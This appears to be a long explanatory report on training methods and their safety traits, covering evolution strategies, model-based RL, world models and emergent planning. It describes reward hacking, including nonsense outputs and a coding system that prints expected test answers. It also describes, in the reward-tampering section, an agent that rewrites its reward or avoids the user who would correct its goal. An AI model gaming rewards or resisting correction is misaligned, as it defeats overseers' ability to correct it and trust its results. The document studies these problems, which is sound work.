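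Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small recurrent language model from scratch with evolution strategies, using only whole numbers. With 1,048,576 copies of the model, it predicted text better than a transformer of similar size trained by gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better), but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, needing 180 times the compute amounts to a delay of ln(180)/ln(6), or 2.9 years. The delay could be quite different at scale, since both models were tiny, had different architectures and had little in common with a commercial training run. Even so, cost clearly decided the choice for pretraining, while for fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model, the cost gap is now small enough for safety traits to influence the choice.

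### Evolving programs and prompts

Evolutionary search can also work on text. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of computer programs. A language model proposes changes to them, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. One program found this way helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could read and debug the code and predict what it would do. In this case, legibility, which helps with safety, was also a practical reason to choose the program.

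Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, applied a similar idea to a model's instructions. They kept the model's weights fixed and used an optimiser called GEPA to rewrite the prompt to earn more reward. In environments with exploitable rewards, the resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language, so the researchers could delete those passages far more easily than they could edit weights. Deleting them made the model behave better while it kept its legitimate gains.

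Both methods make only part of the system readable, because the language models that propose AlphaEvolve's programs and follow GEPA's prompts are still opaque networks trained by gradient descent. Prompting also can't give a model every ability that training can. Biddulph and Carroll therefore tried using a model trained by reinforcement learning to guide the search for prompts, which combined some of the performance of reinforcement learning with the readability of prompts.

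### The evidence on reward hacking

The claim that ES discourages reward hacking comes mainly from one experiment by Qiu and colleagues. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give concise answers and rewarded it only for concision, not correctness, so the model could score well by writing something short and useless.

Developers often guard against this with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities for its answers differ from the base model's. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols when β was 0 or 0.01, but not at higher values. ES never produced them, even though it had no penalty.

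| Method | Average reward | KL divergence | Nonsense in some runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

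Each setting had four runs, and the number after the ± is their standard deviation. The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward and don't show how many of the four did so, which makes GRPO without a strong penalty look better than it was. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much as those of ES, which matches the ratio between the most variable GRPO setting and the steadiest ES setting. Averaging over the settings in the table still gives a ratio of about nine.

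The settings that failed are not unusual. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, point out that many people now use GRPO without the KL penalty, and that a widely used software library turns it off by default. But a fairly weak penalty was enough to stop the nonsense, and GRPO then earned about as much reward as ES. The practical advantage of ES in this experiment was that it didn't require searching for the right β.

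Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method optimises. GRPO improves one model, while ES improves the average reward of a whole neighbourhood of slightly different models. Suppose one set of parameters earns 1.0 by printing symbols, but most sets close to it earn only 0.2. An honest set earns 0.8, and so do its neighbours. GRPO can settle on the first set because it has the higher reward, but ES will favour the honest one. Earlier work by Lehman and colleagues (2018) gives this explanation some support, since much smaller networks trained with ES kept working better after random changes to their parameters.

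Another reason they give is that GRPO chooses tokens at random. Sooner or later it will try an odd symbol, and if the symbol earns a high reward, training makes it more common. The copies in ES always chose their most probable token, so a rare symbol was much less likely to appear. Having the copies choose tokens at random too would show whether the protection comes from the neighbourhood or from this difference in sampling.

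Neither explanation suggests that ES would do much to prevent deliberate cheating. A model that has worked out how its grader operates would probably still cheat after a small random change to its parameters. Models with similar parameters would then also earn a high reward, so ES would favour the cheat just as GRPO does. The exploits that developers now worry about in commercial reinforcement learning are often deliberate, unlike symbols that happen to score well.

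There is also a theoretical reason to doubt this explanation. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the average ES update approaches the ordinary gradient if the noise is small enough for the number of parameters. ES would then climb the reward in the same direction as gradient descent, and would be no more likely to find honest neighbourhoods. The explanation therefore requires noise large enough for the neighbourhood to affect the update. This could be tested by training the same model with smaller and smaller noise and checking whether the nonsense returns.

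The experiment first appeared in September 2025. The February 2026 version of the paper still bases the claim on this one model and task, and Qiu and colleagues repeated the claim in their slides for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They go further in the paper and argue that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the ethical guardrails of the base model. Whether this is true depends on how much else ES changes while training a model on a new task.

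### Forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared ES and GRPO on four maths and reasoning tasks, using two small models, one from Qwen and one from Llama. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were no more than 3 or 4 percentage points, but on Countdown the Llama model scored 15.2% with ES and 37.6% with GRPO.

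Abdi's results contradict those of Qiu and colleagues, who found ES ahead on Countdown for every model. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which both teams tested, ES scored 37.3% in Qiu's tests and 53.0% in Abdi's, while the best reinforcement-learning score was 31.0% in Qiu's and 56.4% in Abdi's. Differences in set-up changed both scores by more than the choice of optimiser did, so neither ranking is good evidence of which optimiser is better. Both teams used the same ES code, so the differences more likely came from the GRPO implementation and the way of testing.

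Abdi and colleagues then checked what the Qwen model had lost by learning Countdown. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Under GRPO, the model's HellaSwag score stayed steady. Under ES, it kept falling after the Countdown score stopped improving at about 200 updates, and it ended about 10% below its best. After 500 updates, the ES model's parameters had moved about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as the GRPO model's. GRPO left about 95% of the parameters almost unchanged, whereas ES altered most of them.

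The study tested forgetting with one model, one training task and one benchmark. Hoy and colleagues ran a broader test in April 2026. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on Countdown, maths, chemistry and reading comprehension, one after another. When the model trained on a single task, ES with 300 updates beat GRPO every time. When it trained on the tasks in sequence, though, runs of that length badly damaged what it had learned earlier, so the researchers cut them to 100 updates per task.

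Even in the shorter runs, the model lost some general knowledge under ES. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while under GRPO it rose to 78.3%. But its score for following instructions rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. Following instructions is closer to a guardrail than academic knowledge is, so the loss on MMLU doesn't settle the claim by Qiu and colleagues. Testing whether the trained models still refuse harmful requests would provide much better evidence.

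Hoy and colleagues explain the forgetting by the same noise that once made ES look hopeless. In directions that don't affect the reward, nothing tells ES which way to go, so the parameters wander at random. After T updates, the expected squared distance from the start is:

α²Td / N

With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion parameters), the formula gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 updates and 173.2 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore a random walk, and by their theory less than a hundred-millionth of each step's squared length lies along the gradient. The corresponding distances for GRPO were only 1.0 and 1.8.

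Most of this wandering doesn't harm the task being trained, because the reward would have corrected it if it did. It does more harm to abilities that the reward doesn't measure. The formula also suggests that fewer updates, more copies or smaller steps would help. More copies require more computation, so a developer might have to spend more to keep the model's other abilities intact.

In August 2026, Ba, Zheng and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on ES in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They trained four models on larger sets of maths problems, using about the same amount of computation for ES and GRPO. ES moved the models' weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the ES models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. When the team reset the smallest 78–93% of the changes ES had made, performance on the target task hardly suffered. They concluded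 that a large movement in the weights need not mean a large change in what a model can do. They thought Abdi and colleagues had probably seen overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a small training set, because Abdi's team had trained on only 200 examples.

Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so overfitting could explain their result too. But their models' scores on new problems from the same tasks kept up with the training scores, which is evidence against overfitting. To separate the two explanations, someone could train for the same number of updates on 200 problems and on 20,000. The extra problems would reduce forgetting if overfitting causes it, but not if the random walk does, because the number of examples doesn't appear in the formula. Until then, ES looks usable for a single round of fine-tuning but risky for a model that must keep learning new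 tasks. Ba and colleagues are also concerned about repeated updates.

### Keeping more ways to be right

A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries can solve it, even though it usually fails. Researchers measure this ability with Pass@K, the proportion of problems for which at least one of K answers is correct. Reinforcement learning often raises Pass@1 but lowers Pass@K for large K, because it makes the kinds of answers that already worked more common and other kinds rarer.

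Ba and colleagues found less of this narrowing with ES. On four sets of competition maths problems, they compared the two methods on a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.7 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| After GRPO | 52.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 |
| After ES | 49.9 | 75.0 | 78.9 |
| After ES, then GRPO | 52.3 | 75.8 | 79.2 |

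GRPO gave better single answers, while ES did slightly better when the model could try many times. The difference was larger for three models trained on school-level maths, where GRPO scored below the base model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports the same pattern. After reinforcement learning, the model never solved some problems that the base model sometimes could, while ES reduced the number of unsolved problems.

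Part of the reason is that ES learns from a varied population. Suppose one copy of the model solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time. If each tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. If a single model that succeeds half the time tries twice, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though the average success rate is the same. Ba and colleagues proved that the updated model can inherit this advantage under certain conditions.

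Broader coverage is mainly a gain in capability, and it could help or harm safety. A model that keeps more of its rare correct answers may also keep more of its rare harmful ones, which a short evaluation would easily miss. In the last row of the table, training with ES first and GRPO second kept most of GRPO's gain in single answers and had the best Pass@32 of all, for the same total number of updates. This result matters more for the choice between approaches, because it shows that a developer can benefit from ES without abandoning gradient descent, which makes ES much easier to adopt than a new architecture.

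### Evolution and misaligned goals

Evolution also has a part in a more general argument about optimisers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argued that training could produce a system with goals of its own. An optimiser selects for good performance on a training objective, and one way for a network to perform well is to search for actions that achieve some goal. That goal only has to lead to good behaviour during training, so it can differ from the training objective. In new situations, the system might pursue it competently at the expense of what its designers wanted.

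Natural selection is their main example of this. It favoured whatever spread genes, and it produced people, who make plans to get things they want, such as food, sex and status. Getting these things used to go along with having descendants, but once contraception was available, many people used it to have sex without having children.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed the comparison between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and other essays. Evolution shapes a person's values only indirectly. It selects genes, which build a brain with certain learning rules and a crude system of rewards, and the person's values then develop through a lifetime of experience. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network itself in response to what it does. He concluded that AI training is most like learning within one lifetime, and that the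 gap between human goals and genetic success is little evidence of how far a network's goals will stray from its training.

This weakens evolution as a guide to how likely misaligned goals are. It does less to weaken the claim that they are possible, which needs only one example of an optimiser producing a system whose goals differ from what it was optimised for. Comparing AI training to learning within a lifetime doesn't remove the worry either. People whose brains reward them for sweet food and approval grow up to care about justice or stamp collecting, and few want only to maximise the brain's reward signal.

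Training a language model with ES resembles natural selection less than the name suggests. ES changes the network's parameters directly, with no genes in between and no lifetime of learning after each change. By Pope's argument, this groups ES with gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues support that grouping with a proof that the two methods can follow the same direction on average. The evolutionary analogy therefore gives no special reason to expect misaligned goals from ES.

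Some experiments suggest that good generalisation comes mostly from a network's architecture rather than from gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues trained small image classifiers without gradients. One of their methods drew random parameters until a network fit all the training images. These networks classified new images about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. This may be because, among the solutions that fit the training data, the architecture makes those that generalise well more common than those that don't.

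Chiang and colleagues' result is weak evidence about large language models, because random guessing works only for small networks and very few training images. Hoy and colleagues found a compatible result at a larger scale. Training with ES and GRPO moved their models' parameters in almost unrelated directions, yet models with parameters partway between the two performed about as well as either. But the ES and GRPO models differed in how much general knowledge they had kept, so equal accuracy on a task doesn't guarantee equal behaviour elsewhere. Chiang and colleagues measured accuracy on new images of the same kind, and a network can classify those accurately while pursuing a goal that its designers never intended.

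## Model-based against model-free reinforcement learning

GRPO and evolution strategies are model-free reinforcement learning methods, which adjust a system according to the rewards it earned without predicting what its actions would lead to. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system learns how the world responds to its actions and uses that knowledge to plan or practise. This could make the system safer, because engineers could change its goal without retraining it, it could learn about dangers in simulation, and people could check a plan before the system carried it out. Developers of language models have still mostly used model-free methods.

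### Two ways to learn from reward

In both approaches, a system called the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. A transition model gives the probability of each possible new state:

p(s′ | s, a)

A model-based agent estimates these probabilities from experience. To choose an action, it simulates several sequences of actions, which researchers call rollouts, and adds up the reward that each would earn:

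G = R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …

R is the reward function, s₁ is the first state the agent would reach, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count more than later ones. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, looks at the result and plans again.

A model-free agent doesn't predict s′. In Q-learning, a common model-free method, the agent keeps a value Q(s, a) for every action in every state, which estimates the total reward that will follow. It corrects the value after each step:

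Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is the value of the best action in the new state. Other model-free methods, including GRPO, directly adjust the policy, the rule that turns states into actions.

Suppose an agent lives in a corridor of five squares, A to E, and starts each trial in C. Entering E earns 1 point and ends the trial. With γ = 0.9, a fully trained Q-learning agent has these values:

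| Square | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Now the goal moves to A, and entering E ends the trial with no reward. Engineers give the model-based agent the new reward function. It already has a model of the corridor, so it simulates two steps left (a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9) and two steps right (a return of 0), then goes to A in two moves.

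The Q-learning agent still goes right. If α is 0.5 and it always takes the action with the higher value, it walks to E once, gets nothing, and then wanders between B, C and D while the old values shrink. It first reaches A on its twentieth move.

The difference affects how easily engineers can correct a system's goals. The planner's goal is in R, so engineers can replace R and keep everything the planner knows about the corridor. Each of the Q-learning agent's values combines the old goal with the layout of the corridor, so engineers can't change the goal separately. They have to retrain the agent, and during retraining it still acts partly on the old goal.

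Two things make the contrast less sharp. First, engineers can train a model-free agent on many goals and give it the current one as an input, much as a user instructs a language model. The agent can then switch goals immediately, but reliably only to goals like those it was trained on. Second, many model-based systems use the model to simulate experience for training a policy with a model-free method, and don't plan as they act. A new goal then requires retraining, although the agent can retrain in simulation.

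### What a learned model saves and costs

The main commercial argument for using a model is that the system needs less experience to learn. In 2019, some of the best model-free methods needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps to learn an Atari video game, the equivalent of several weeks of play. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, which learned from 102,400 steps, or just under two hours of play.

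SimPLe starts by playing at random and recording the screen. It trains a network to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the chosen action. It then uses a model-free method to train a policy inside this simulated game, and runs the improved policy in the real game to record another 6,400 steps. SimPLe repeats this cycle 15 times. On more than half of the 26 games tested, a leading model-free system called Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to reach the same score. On Freeway, it needed more than ten times as much.

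In exchange, SimPLe used a lot of computation. It practised for 15.2 million simulated steps, about 150 for every real one, and a neural network had to produce every frame. The network's errors also compounded, because each prediction became part of the input to the next. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 61% chance of getting 50 in a row right (0.99⁵⁰) and a 0.004% chance of getting 1,000 right. SimPLe therefore went back to a real recorded frame every 50 steps. Its advantage also disappeared with more data, and at 500,000 real steps it was level with PPO, a standard model-free method.

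van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, questioned whether SimPLe's saving came from its model. Rainbow stores its past steps and learns from them repeatedly, which researchers call experience replay. For any step the agent has already taken, the recording is exactly right, so a learned model can at best equal it. The team changed a few of Rainbow's settings to suit a small amount of data, mainly by making it learn from its recordings four times as often. Rainbow then matched SimPLe's score after 70,000 steps, was about 25% ahead by 100,000, and did better on 17 of the 26 games. It replayed 3.2 million steps, far fewer than SimPLe had simulated, and replaying a step is cheaper than predicting one.

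Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe, and a revised version of their paper reports a tie with the retuned Rainbow at 13 games each. They had originally tuned Rainbow for runs of a million steps, so much of the gap they first reported came from the choice of baseline. Most of the reduction in experience needed came from doing more computation on each piece of experience, which an agent can do without a model.

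van Hasselt and colleagues still found a use for models. In a small maze, an agent that used its model to look ahead from its current position learned faster, and looking further ahead helped more. If the model wrongly predicts a shortcut, the agent tries it, fails and gets the data to correct the model. It is riskier to train on imagined steps as if they had really happened. The team proved that this can make an agent's values grow without limit, even in a setting where ordinary replay is stable.

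Whether a model is worth its cost depends on how much a real step costs. If the model saves 100,000 real steps but needs 15.2 million simulated ones, it saves money only when a real step costs more than about 150 times as much as a simulated one, and training the model raises that threshold. An Atari emulator can produce a frame with far less computation than a neural network needs to imitate one, whereas a robot's steps take real time, wear out its parts and sometimes break things.

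Experience is cheap to collect for language models. When a language model answers a maths problem, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the text with that token added. This transition model is known exactly, so it doesn't have to be learned. A developer can generate thousands of attempts at once and have a program check the answers. Search could still help to choose which partial answers to continue, but DeepSeek tried a tree search for its R1 reasoning model and abandoned it. When a language model uses software or the web, the responses it gets are less predictable, but developers can still collect experience by running many copies of a test computer. Model-based methods lost here mainly because experience cost too little to justify learning a model of the environment.

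### The return of world models

Learned models remained useful where experience is hard to collect, such as in autonomous helicopter flight and robotic fabric handling. The best-known general system is Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. SimPLe predicted every pixel, but Dreamer compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) explains that Dreamer's second version learned from outcomes imagined in this compact form to reduce the amount of real experience it needed. The third version, DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

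Investors have since put large sums into "world models", the current name for models that predict how an environment will change. Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In June 2026, Amazon and the investment arms of the chip makers Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million funding round for another start-up, Odyssey ML, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026).

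LeCun set out his design in 2022. A world model uses a method called JEPA to predict abstract features of the future instead of pixels, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted outcomes score best. A separate module calculates the score, so engineers could change the system's goals or add safety limits in that module, as with the planner in the corridor.

Capability is the main attraction, however. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) likewise describes world models as the next frontier for scientists who see too many limitations in language models. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). If these companies'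 products turn out better than the alternatives, any safety traits they bring will have a negative alignment tax. The companies haven't yet shown that their products are better, and Tech Times reports that May 2026 papers from LeCun's own circle found current models still brittle.

A system built with a "world model" also doesn't necessarily plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. A company could build an excellent world model, train a model-free policy inside it, and install only the policy in its robots. Those robots would then have no separate goal for engineers to correct.

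### Learning about danger without meeting it

A model-free agent normally has to take an unsafe action, such as driving off a cliff, to learn to avoid it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way round this called ReQueST. It first trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, then uses that model to generate hypothetical scenes. A person labels the events in each scene as good, unsafe or neutral, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict these labels.

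ReQueST generates scenes for a person to label, choosing those most likely to improve its reward model. It chooses scenes where several copies of the reward model disagree, and scenes unlike any that a person has labelled. It also chooses scenes with the lowest predicted reward, which help to show what is dangerous, and scenes with the highest, where a person may see that the prediction is wrong. Labelling the high-reward scenes can expose reward hacking before the agent acts in the real environment. When the reward model is good enough, the agent plans with it and the model of the environment.

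In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, ReQueST recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues used a program in place of human users. They also trained the model of the environment on random movements, which in the real world could cause the accidents that the method is meant to prevent.

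*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) removed both shortcuts. Its agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours carefully exploring the arena to gather data for the world model. Contractors spent another 10 hours labelling generated video clips by drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. The finished agent compared 128 simulated futures, followed the best one for 50 steps and planned again.

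The ReQueST process caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training a model-free agent, and most of its falls were the contractors' own mistakes. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. This is strong evidence that the method can work with real people, but it doesn't show how much the model itself helped, because ReQueST also learned from 160 hours of mostly safe human behaviour that the model-free agent didn't have. A model-free agent that first imitated the contractors would have been a fairer comparison.

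Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the training without any recordings that contained a fall. The agent was about as safe as before, probably because the contractors could see the edge coming and gave low scores for going near it. Drivers can't see black ice coming in the same way, and a model trained only on careful driving may predict that the car will grip the road.

Other methods reduce dangerous trials but don't eliminate them. *SafeDreamer* (2023) adds a safety cost to Dreamer. Its policy learns in imagination to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, and λ rises when the agent causes too much harm. If a plan earns 10 points of reward at a cost of 2, it is worth 8 when λ is 1 but only 2 when λ is 4. The method achieved nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. However, SafeDreamer collects its first data with random actions and keeps acting in the environment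 throughout training, so it learns which actions are harmful partly by taking them. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) avoids new trials by training a driving policy on recorded data, with DreamerV3 as the simulator. What the policy learns about accidents therefore depends on what the recordings contain.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent may be able to change how people or programs calculate its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this with a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to deliver diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. A user on the grid will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip the sign of either reward itself by stepping on a tile.

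A standard agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive:

Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ is the setting of the reward function at time t. Because the agent can influence future settings, its best plan is to change both to +1 and deliver everything. The proposed solution is to judge every simulated future by the setting at the time of planning, k:

Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

The agent no longer gets any reward just for changing the setting later. But what it does next depends on whether its plans account for how a new setting would change its own behaviour.

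| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the present setting and allows for its own future change | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the present setting and ignores its own future change | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

An agent that foresees the correction has a reason to avoid it, because once corrected it would stop collecting rocks. Using the present reward function therefore removes the reason to tamper but can add a reason to resist people who want to fix the goal. An agent that ignores how the correction would change its later behaviour has neither reason.

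An agent needs a model to score imagined futures with its present reward function, but it may not need one to be open to correction. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning naturally ignores changes to its goal, while some versions of SARSA, another model-free method, naturally take them into account. The choice between model-based and model-free methods therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will resist having its goal changed.

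Their results are theoretical and rest on assumptions that real systems may violate. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can see the agent's goal and react to it, for example, the agent may gain by changing that goal. Tampering is also only a small part of reward hacking. A coding system tampers with the reward if it edits its tests, but this solution doesn't stop it from writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, because that leaves the reward function unchanged.

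### Whether anyone can read the plan

A planner in a simple grid is easy to inspect because its plan is a list of actions, each with a predicted result and a score. A person can reject the plan before the agent moves. ReQueST relied on this kind of inspection, and the contractors could judge the invented scenes only because the model produced them as video.

The need to save computation has also made model-based systems less legible, because predicting video takes a lot of computation and more efficient designs do less of it. Dreamer predicts the future as latent states. Engineers can train a decoder to turn these states back into images, but the agent doesn't need the images to practise. DeepMind's MuZero searches through possible futures with a learned model, which its designers trained to predict only what the search uses, such as rewards and good moves. Its internal states don't have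 to correspond to anything a person could picture. JEPA deliberately doesn't predict pixels, because most visual detail is irrelevant to the task.

An image of the predicted future may show a robot carrying a cup across a room without showing why the agent gave that plan a high score. An agent that learns its policy by practising inside the model, as Dreamer does, makes no explicit plan when it acts. Running the model to see what it predicts for a given policy is a useful test, but engineers can't read the agent's reasons from the result.

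### Exploiting errors and planning further ahead

When an agent plans by choosing the plan with the best predicted result, it often chooses one that its model overestimates. Suppose 128 plans are equally good, and the model misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan that looks best will, on average, look about 2.6 points better than it is, or about 3.9 points better if there are 10,000 plans. A more thorough search can therefore lead the agent to choose a worse plan and be more confident in it.

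This resembles reward hacking, except that the flaw is in the agent's world model rather than its reward. Acting on the plan produces data that corrects the world model. This is fine in a maze but dangerous on a road. ReQueST generates scenes that help find errors in the reward model, and it penalises scenes to which the world model assigns low probability. Neither the scenes nor the penalty reveals errors in the world model's high-confidence predictions.

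Models can also make an agent more capable of harm. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that an accurate model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience. This lets engineers correct a bad goal immediately, but it would also let a thief who stole the system replace a good goal just as fast. If the designers have specified the goal badly, a better planner will also pursue it over longer periods and in more indirect ways. The agent that avoided the user on the grid needed this kind of foresight.

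### Models inside model-free agents

A model-free agent can learn to plan without being given a model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent's network runs its three layers three times before each move. Earlier work found that this design outperformed MuZero at Sokoban.

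The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting, the routes became more accurate.

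A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the team also changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. Then they altered the network's activations to indicate the long route. Changes to the third layer made the player take the long route and solve the level 98.8% of the time, and push the box along the long route 80.6% of the time. Random changes of a similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

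In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced some of the mechanism in a network that plays Sokoban. They found connections that encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a transition model. Other connections carry a negative signal back from an obstacle and erase the last few steps of a plan, so an alternative can take over. This is strong evidence of planning, but only for one kind of task. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in another simple game and in a different network design, but left open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

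Richens and colleagues approached the question mathematically. They considered agents that can pursue many goals, each made of up to n steps, and that succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They proved that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out the transition probabilities of its environment, with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

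P is the true probability. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n = 101 and at most 0.024 when n = 1,001.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, and the agent will try it ten times. It can aim for the door to open at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. When k is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance. When k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A competent agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k goes from 6 to 7, and an observer can infer from its choices alone that the door opens about 70% of the time.

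The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can see all of them. It also doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens's team proved that even an optimal agent of that kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random, see only part of their environment, or can achieve a smaller range of goals. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent in a sufficiently large world will be competent at every goal, so its behaviour can reveal only parts of a model.

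Richens and colleagues also note that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. This distinction matters in the corridor, where the Q-learning agent's values contained some information about how the squares connect, but the agent had no way to use it when the goal moved.

Together, these results weaken the claim that model-free methods avoid the dangers of planning. A model-free agent that can handle long and varied tasks has probably learned a model of its environment, and may use it to plan even if nobody designed it to. The safety advantages of a designed planner are harder to get in such an agent. To redirect a plan in the Sokoban network, the researchers had to guess which concepts the agent used, train probes on 3,000 games and build special levels to test the result. A planner with a separate reward function could have been redirected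 with one change to that function.

Richens and colleagues suggest that engineers could recover some of the lost benefit by extracting a world model from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's plans. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But it estimates one transition at a time, and a household robot or a web-browsing agent faces far too many states to list.

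## Cheap training signals: human text and automatically checked answers

Every training method needs a signal that measures how well the system is doing. Engineers wrote the corridor planner's reward function by hand, and contractors supplied the labels for ReQueST. Both kinds of signal are hard to get for ordinary work, such as drafting a contract. Developers have twice turned to a cheaper signal. They first moved from game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to models that predict human text. Since about 2024, they have added a lot of RL on tasks whose answers a program can check.

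### From game scores to human text

Many of the best-known AI systems of the 2010s learned to play games. An agent started with random parameters, played an enormous number of games and learned from the score. Games suit this method because they come with an environment and a score. Most useful work has neither, since no program can simulate how a client will react to a contract or reliably score the contract.

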